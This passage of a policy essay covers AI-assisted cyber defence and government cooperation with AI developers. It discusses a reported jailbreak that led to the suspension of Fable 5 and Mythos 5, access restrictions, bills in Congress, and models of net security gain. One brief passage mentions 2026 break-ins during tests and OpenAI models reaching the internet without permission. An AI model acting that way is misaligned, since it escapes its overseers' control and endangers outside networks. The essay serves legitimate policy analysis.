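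By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's claim that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he is not a neutral judge. Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. There is no public evidence on whether the switch weakened the Pentagon's cyber defences. The Pentagon had six months, plenty of money and several companies eager for the work, advantages that a small hospital would not have.

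### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, which left defenders no time to prepare.

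The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, says that Amazon reportedly told the government about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that this made officials worry about China. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic understood the concern to be about Fable 5, the more widely available model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The two accounts would be consistent if getting past Fable 5's safeguards exposed abilities that Anthropic had meant only for vetted users of Mythos 5.

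The Commerce Department relaxed the rule in stages. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison, 2026). The next day, Fable 5 returned to international users, 19 days after the withdrawal, with tighter safeguards.

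Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. Customers using the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because Anthropic was obeying the law. Defense One reported that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits.

The direct harm was probably modest, because defenders could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or a competitor's. There is no public record of a break-in caused by the outage. But the outage used up about an eighth of defenders' remaining head start, since attackers could download a model with similar hacking ability by early November, about 145 days after the letter. A hospital that had replaced its night staff with Fable 5 would have been in much more danger, but few organisations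 can have relied so heavily on such a new model.

### Reasons to restrict access

Restricting access can protect defenders. Project Glasswing depends on keeping a model from most people while a few use it to repair their software. If somebody finds a jailbreak that lets any customer write exploits, attackers can use it for as long as the model stays online. Rivals can also distil the model during that time, and the developer cannot take back the answers they copy. Officials who wait for complete evidence before restricting access may therefore act too late.

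A developer may be slow to shut off a model because it loses money while the model is off and may underestimate the danger. Anthropic accepts that it should not always make this decision itself. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a clear and fair legal process.

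These arguments support acting quickly against a jailbreak, but they are weaker reasons for restricting access by nationality. Under the letter, a British hospital would have lost access to Fable 5 while an American criminal could have kept using it. Foreign spies can also use stolen American accounts. Anthropic stopped the jailbreak by switching the models off for everybody until it had tightened the safeguards, so the outage may have prevented some attacks. The government has not published enough about the jailbreak for outsiders to compare that benefit with the harm to defenders.

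### Countries without a frontier developer

For most governments, the people who decide on access to frontier AI are in another country. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and made all fifty of the top-ranked models. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of how countries defend their computer systems, and that events in June showed a foreign government can cut off access within days, regardless of alliances. Attackers would keep their own tools, because they can download open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts. They conclude that a country that loses access has weaker defences against better-armed attackers.

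Governments can also use access as a bargaining tool. When the Commerce Department exempted some partners before others, it showed that a government can restore access selectively and could demand concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

Most countries could not realistically build a rival to Mythos, because it would take billions of dollars, enormous amounts of electricity and researchers whom the leading companies already employ. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper measures, so that losing access to a model weakens a country's defences without removing them.

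| Measure | What a country does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Obtains published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies | The supplying government may break its promise in a crisis |
| Several suppliers | Uses at least two developers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model | Costs more, and each supplier brings its own security risks |
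| Its own computers | Stores open weights at home and runs them there, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The largest models need a lot of hardware: Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3 |
| Shared computers | Pays for supercomputers together with other countries | The partners must agree who comes first in an emergency |
| Skilled people | Trains staff to test, adapt and run models | They may leave for better-paid work abroad |
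| Basic security | Installs patches, protects passwords and monitors networks | Some attackers will still get in |

Basic security for essential services is the best value for a poor country. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on it "almost certainly" protects people better today than a pound spent on training a model.

An open-weight model can replace a closed one for some defensive work, but not all. A country that lost access to American models today could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's test of attacks on a small company network. It could use the model to sort alerts, review code and investigate break-ins. But the country would still need early access to a closed model to give its defenders a head start, because attackers can download open-weight models too.

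Open-weight models may not always be available either. China could stop its companies from releasing them, and in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others responded that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side in Washington that week. They may be right about the danger, but restrictions would also make customers more dependent on companies like them. A government that wants a reliable fallback should therefore store the weights while it lawfully can, and practise switching to them.

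Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it, though critics could reply that the June order was a mistake that Washington corrected within three weeks and is unlikely to repeat. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly warned in June that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

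Britain is better placed than most. It has AISI, the NCSC and growing public computing power, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, are stronger when they work together. The Netherlands, for example, has the world's leading maker of machines for producing advanced chips, and Britain has some of the best model testers. Together they could offer Washington more in return for guaranteed access than either could alone.

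The US government could also reassure its allies without giving up much. Woodward and Rogoyski want it to publish the criteria for restricting a model and to let allied cyber agencies, operators of essential services and incident responders keep their access when it cuts off everyone else. The exemptions of 26 June were a late, improvised version of such an arrangement. If officials had agreed them in advance, a British team investigating a cyber breach at a hospital could have kept working.

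### The case for voluntary terms

The executive order of 2 June does not authorise any licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its authority under a 2018 export law to require a licence for every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's clause on licensing therefore gives developers less protection than it seems to.

Voluntary cooperation is fast. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing without waiting for a new law, and developers agreed to the framework for government review of new models nine weeks after the June order. The parties can also change the terms when a new model makes them obsolete. And a company may be more open with officials about a weakness in its model if they can't use the information to fine it.

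The disadvantages are that a company can refuse to join, leave when the terms become inconvenient or do the minimum. The August framework is also secret. A water company cannot find out what the developers promised, so it cannot complain if they break those promises. The secrecy also makes it hard for members of Congress to judge whether the arrangement works.

Trust also depends on whether companies can safely refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties support the request and say the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". The developers who agreed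 to the framework in August had all seen what happened to Anthropic in February. A company that joins out of fear may share as little as it can, and the government could not enforce a voluntary framework as it could a law.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, could make officials' dealings with developers more orderly. According to Geller, it will also deal with civil society groups and is meant to keep America competitive. But it does not include CISA, the agency that knows the most about how hospitals and water companies would cope if officials withdrew another model, so CISA may not take part in discussions about doing so.

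### Three proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to replace voluntary terms with compulsory ones. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

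| Proposal | Main backer | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Has one Republican supporter | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable when their models harm outsiders unintentionally, and lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

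Unlike the August framework, a law is public and developers cannot opt out of it. A company or a hospital could also ask a court to enforce it, if Congress gave them that right. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give developers a financial reason to contain their models during tests, when the 2026 break-ins happened. The evaluators inside companies might have noticed in May that OpenAI's models were reaching the internet without permission.

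Compulsory rules can also delay defence. If approval under the MONITOR Act took a month, defenders would get the model a month later, unless the law let chosen defenders use it during the review. Rules written for this year's models may also be out of date when they take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed, while open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. By the time the rules applied, attackers could probably download models better than any that existed when the Act passed.

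A power to block dangerous models could also lead to another sudden withdrawal like the one in June. To prevent that, Congress could require officials to give written reasons, warn operators of essential services when it is safe, and exempt people responding to an attack. It could also require developers to tell hospitals before ending a service for commercial reasons.

Congress can make some parts of cooperation compulsory and leave others voluntary. There is a good case for legally requiring a company to report when its model breaks into someone else's network, because the company has an incentive to stay silent. For threat intelligence, legal protection and a trusted contact at an agency will probably achieve more than a penalty. The value of this intelligence depends on speed and on details that no law can list in advance, so a company that shares only what the law requires may leave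 out the part that matters.

### When the regulator is also a customer

A government that buys a model may find it hard to regulate the developer fairly, and may be too lenient. Until this year, the Pentagon's classified work depended on one company's models, Anthropic's Claude. If a regulator had found a serious danger in Claude, blocking it would have disrupted military operations, and generals would have pressed for an exception. A developer can strengthen its position by offering agencies free access or placing engineers inside them, as Anthropic reportedly did at the NSA. Even if the help is genuine, it may make officials reluctant to act against the company.

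A customer can also be too harsh if it uses its powers to win a contract dispute. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon had done this, and noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal label was signed, Michael sent Anthropic new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The D.C. Circuit's majority considered the Pentagon's fears reasonable, but even if they were, the Pentagon was judging a company it was still bargaining with.

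Competitors can profit when a regulator acts against one developer, so officials have reason to check competitors' warnings carefully. For example, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its own, though this doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the decision.

A government that buys AI models can regulate them more fairly if it has several suppliers, because it can suspend one model and keep using another. It can also assign buying and regulating to separate agencies. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NSA has a similar conflict because it both classifies frontier models and uses them. A regulator in the Commerce Department would have less of a conflict as a customer, but the department also promotes American exports, so it might hesitate to restrict a product that sells well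 abroad. It also sent the letter of 12 June without published criteria.

Courts can correct an unfair decision, but they are slow. Anthropic waited six months for Judge Lin's final ruling, though she had blocked much of the ban within about a month. The June outage lasted 19 days, less time than a court would normally take to decide a case about it. A ruling may make officials more careful next time, but a hospital that loses access to its model needs a substitute within a day.

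## How to measure a net gain in security

A sudden loss of access to a model is one of several ways in which cooperation can harm the defenders who rely on it. Whether cooperation is still worthwhile depends on how that harm compares with the attacks it prevents. For each type of attacker, such as ransomware gangs or foreign intelligence services, the expected harm in a year is

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

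Total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each type of attacker. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, repairs reduce the chance of success, and resilience reduces the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. This split is useful because AI can attract new attackers as well as help existing ones attack more often.

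The net security gain from cooperation is

harm without cooperation − harm with cooperation − harm that cooperation itself causes

The last term includes attacks with stolen models or leaked flaw reports, tests that get out of control, and outages. Each loss should be counted only once. If a gang breaks into a hospital's network using a flaw report it stole from a clearinghouse, the damage belongs in the last term, not the second.

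The formula leaves out what defence costs. A scheme that costs £30 million and prevents £20 million of harm makes people safer, but the money might have done more good elsewhere.

### Choosing the comparison

The right way to measure what cooperation achieves is to compare it with a world that has the same AI models but no cooperation, because ending cooperation would not take the models away from attackers. Suppose attacks caused £100 million of harm a year before AI models could hack. With the new models, they would cause £160 million a year without cooperation, and they cause £130 million with it. Cooperation therefore prevents £30 million of harm a year, before subtracting any that it causes. A minister who compared this year with the years before AI would wrongly conclude that cooperation had failed, because harm rose by £30 million.

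Murray and colleagues compare the present with a world where attackers make little or no use of AI, to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. They estimate that AI increased the risk from seven of the nine kinds of attack they studied, but advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their results cannot show whether cooperation helps, because AI could raise the total harm even if cooperation kept it lower than it would otherwise be.

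Measuring a net gain also requires estimating who would have had the models without cooperation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that publishing a model matters less if attackers or defenders would probably have had the same abilities anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates this separately for attackers and defenders. In its main example, a developer restricts its model, and skilled attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, the attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50 per cent. Releasing the model to everyone at the start would therefore have raised the defenders' chance of having the capability by then by 50 percentage points, and the skilled attackers' by only 39.

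Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Unskilled attackers have hardly any other way to get such a model, so a public release gives them almost its full benefit. The waiting times are assumed rather than measured, but they show why Project Glasswing could compare well with an immediate public release and less well with some other plan, or the reverse. Anyone who claims a net gain in security should therefore say which alternative they are comparing against.

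### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A developer acting alone could account for part of the £30 million in the example. The table extends the example to separate the effects of AI on defence, of private early access and of government help.

| Who has what | Harm per year |
|---|---|
| Only attackers have the new models | £200m |
| Attackers and defenders get them at the same time | £160m |
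| A developer gives chosen defenders early access | £140m |
| Government adds intelligence, testing and help with repairs | £130m |

Suppose using AI for defence prevents £40 million of harm, early access prevents another £20 million and government help another £10 million. If the developer would have given early access anyway, the government can take credit only for the last £10 million. The credit each measure gets also depends on the order in which they are counted, because a warning from an intelligence agency may be worth more to a company that has no special model.

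Studies of Glasswing mainly measure the effect of private early access. The Chinese firms in Mosk's comparison could use other AI models, such as GLM-5.2, which scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing test. His results therefore show what a better model added, but they are little help in estimating what would have happened if defenders had no AI. The government played some part during those months, since Gold Eagle opened in July, but Mosk does not estimate its contribution.

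His comparison could also miss benefits to firms outside the scheme. Outside researchers who moved away from the Glasswing firms' code reported more flaws in Chinese products, although that finding is based on few people. If the firms he used for comparison also benefited, the difference between the two groups would understate the total effect of early access.

Epoch AI found a similar jump in serious flaws disclosed by 21 large technology companies after Glasswing began. But comparing counts from before and after the launch doesn't separate the three effects, because public models were improving at the same time.

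### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They compare defence to building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go through the gap.

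Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, both at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers have 9 that defenders missed. If each finds 50, attackers have 25. If each finds 90, attackers again have 9, and if both find everything, they have none. When both sides search more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Better AI has much the same effect as more investment, so it could follow this pattern.

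Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they may when they use similar models, defenders do better than they would under the formula's assumptions.

The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, which is too optimistic when customers install patches late. To allow for this, let *c* be the share of machines patched in time, and count a flaw still open on half the machines as half a flaw. The number of useful flaws is then *A* × (1 − *cD*/*N*).

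| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Useful flaws if every machine is patched in time | Useful flaws if half are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When only half the machines get the patch in time, every increase in searching for vulnerabilities helps attackers. More searching eventually favours defenders only if more than half the machines get the patch in time. Whether better AI eventually helps defenders may therefore depend on installing patches faster.

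Early access works differently, because defenders improve first. If each side finds 20 of the 100 flaws and every machine is patched in time, attackers have 16 useful ones. If a new model doubles what its users can find, that number rises to 24 when both sides get it but falls to 12 when only defenders do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in which attackers can also work back from a patch to the flaw. It finds that defenders' security depends on how far their AI is ahead of the attackers', and that improving both equally can leave defenders worse off. The paper relies on a panel of AI models to estimate each side's abilities, so its conclusion about the gap is more useful than its exact figures.

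The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gap is hard to maintain because the same tools find flaws for repair and for attack. The balance therefore depends partly on decisions about access, research funding and standards. For instance, there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. This is a bigger problem for a hospital, which has to be careful about adopting a tool that might fail, than for a criminal, who can try anything.

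Measuring a net gain in security does not require settling whether cyberspace favours attackers, because cooperation can reduce harm even if attackers keep the overall advantage. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* uses a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, to dispute the common view that they have that advantage. Lohn thinks a single verdict is probably impossible, because the balance can refer to money, damage, coercion or even the nuisance of remembering passwords.

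### One example, three outcomes

In a hypothetical country, attackers and defenders already use AI, but the government and AI developers do not cooperate. Criminals attempt 10,000 cyberattacks a year, of which 2 per cent succeed and do £500,000 of damage each. A hostile state attempts 50 a year, of which 20 per cent succeed and do £5 million of damage each. The expected annual harm is £100 million from criminals and £50 million from the state, or £150 million in total.

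The government and an AI developer then start working together to find and fix flaws. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the following:

- Patches show criminals where the flaws are. If no customer installs them in time, the criminals' success rate rises to 2.2 per cent. If every customer does, it falls to 1.2 per cent. In between, it changes in proportion.
- The state finds flaws by itself, so patches do not help it. Its success rate stays at 20 per cent if nobody installs them in time and falls in proportion to 16 per cent if everybody does.
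- Cooperation does not change the number of attempts or the damage per success, unless somebody steals the model.
- False alarms and delays to other defenders' access do £5 million of harm.
- Only the hostile state might steal the model, and it could do so only because of the cooperation. With the model it would make 100 attempts, and 30 per cent would succeed, for £150 million of harm.

| | Fast repair, secure developer | Slow repair, secure developer | Fast repair, stolen model |
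|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who install patches in time | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Harm without cooperation | £150m | £150m | £150m |
| Harm from criminals, with cooperation | £70m | £100m | £70m |
| Harm from the state, with cooperation | £42m | £48m | £42m |
| Harm that cooperation causes | £5m | £5m | £113m |
| **Net gain** | **£33m** | **−£3m** | **−£75m** |

In the last column, the state does £150 million of harm instead of £42 million. The extra £108 million counts as harm that cooperation causes.

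If nobody steals the model, the net gain is £60 million times the share of customers who install patches in time, minus £15 million. When that share falls below 25 per cent, the gain becomes a loss because the scheme's costs and the help that patches give to criminals outweigh the protection.

The expected harm from theft depends on how likely it is. With fast repair, cooperation is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of theft is below about 31 per cent (33 ÷ 108). If only half the customers install patches in time, the limit falls to 14 per cent. A thief might also steal the model from a developer working alone, so only the change that cooperation makes to the chance of theft should count. If government help makes theft less likely, that is an argument for cooperation.

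Resilience matters most when repair is slow. If cooperation in the second case also helped victims recover faster and cut the damage from each successful attack by a tenth, it would prevent another £15 million of harm, turning the £3 million loss into a gain of about £12 million.

Commey treats the head start as a race in which defenders must finish repairs before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. The calculation here assumes that each side's chance of finishing in the next week stays the same however long it has waited. If defenders need 10 weeks on average, attackers need 30, and the public release comes after 20, defenders win about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders also need 30 weeks on average, they win only 37 per cent.

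### Whose security counts

Accurate figures for the net gain from early access can differ widely, depending on whose losses they count. For example, early access might cut the losses of Glasswing's members by £40 million a year. Some attackers might move to smaller organisations in the same country, raising their losses by £10 million, and others might move abroad, raising losses there by £35 million. The members would gain £40 million and the country £30 million, but the world as a whole would lose £5 million.

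Counting only the members' gain can also underestimate the net gain in security. When Microsoft patches Windows, it protects clinics in countries that have no agreement with any AI developer, and a measure of Microsoft's losses leaves out that benefit.

A government answers to its own citizens, so it will look first at the net gain for its own country. But it should also publish an estimate for all countries, because harm abroad matters too and attacks cross borders easily. A flaw that one government keeps secret can be used to disrupt an ally's hospitals, as happened with WannaCry.

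Adding up losses in money creates another bias. A theft of £5 million from a bank counts for 50 times as much as £100,000 of damage at a clinic, even if the clinic had to turn away patients and the bank's customers noticed nothing. Days of lost medical care or water supply should therefore appear next to the financial total.

### Better measures of success

Companies and governments tend to report what is easy to count, such as the number of flaws that Glasswing's members or the British government's pilots found. That number rises whenever people search harder, even if attackers would never have found the flaws. The number of patches issued is a little better, but Mosk acknowledges that a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it. Signed agreements are even weaker evidence, because partners can sign one and then share almost nothing.

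Even the number of attacks can mislead. Bengio and colleagues point out that a recorded increase may come from AI or from better detection. A scheme that helped hospitals detect more break-ins could therefore appear to have increased them.

The following measures are closer to the harm in the formula, though each has its own difficulty.

| Measure | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
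| Time from finding a flaw to an installed patch | How long customers are exposed | Makers cannot see machines that are cut off from the internet |
| Rediscovery of flaws found with AI | How many repairs attackers might have made necessary | Separate teams have to compare what they found |
| Losses among small organisations | Whether protection reaches those with the fewest defenders | Many victims do not report attacks |
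| Time to restore essential services | How much damage a successful attack does | Serious attacks are rare, so exercises have to fill the gaps |
| Thefts, leaks, test accidents and outages | Harm from the cooperation itself | The people responsible have reasons to keep quiet |

Average patching times can hide the customers who account for most of the exposure. Suppose half of 10,000 machines get a patch after 7 days and the other half after 90. Together they are exposed for 485,000 machine-days. Cutting the faster group's wait to one day would remove only 6 per cent of that exposure, while cutting the slower group's to 30 days would remove 62 per cent. A scheme that reported only how quickly its best customers installed patches would leave out the slower group, which accounts for 93 per cent of the exposure.

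To find out what government adds, officials also need a fair comparison group. When more hospitals or utilities apply for a programme than it can take, officials could choose among them by lottery and track both those admitted and those turned away. Hospitals that volunteer early may already have better security, so comparing them with hospitals that never applied could exaggerate the benefit.

Small trials may not show whether a programme reduces break-ins. If 4 per cent of hospitals normally suffer a break-in each year, about 10 in a group of 250 without help would suffer one. A programme that halved the risk would reduce that to about 5, but chance alone could easily produce the same difference. With 2,500 hospitals in each group, the expected numbers would be 100 and 50, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance. Even the smaller trial could show within months whether hospitals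 were patching faster, because patch installation times are available for every machine.
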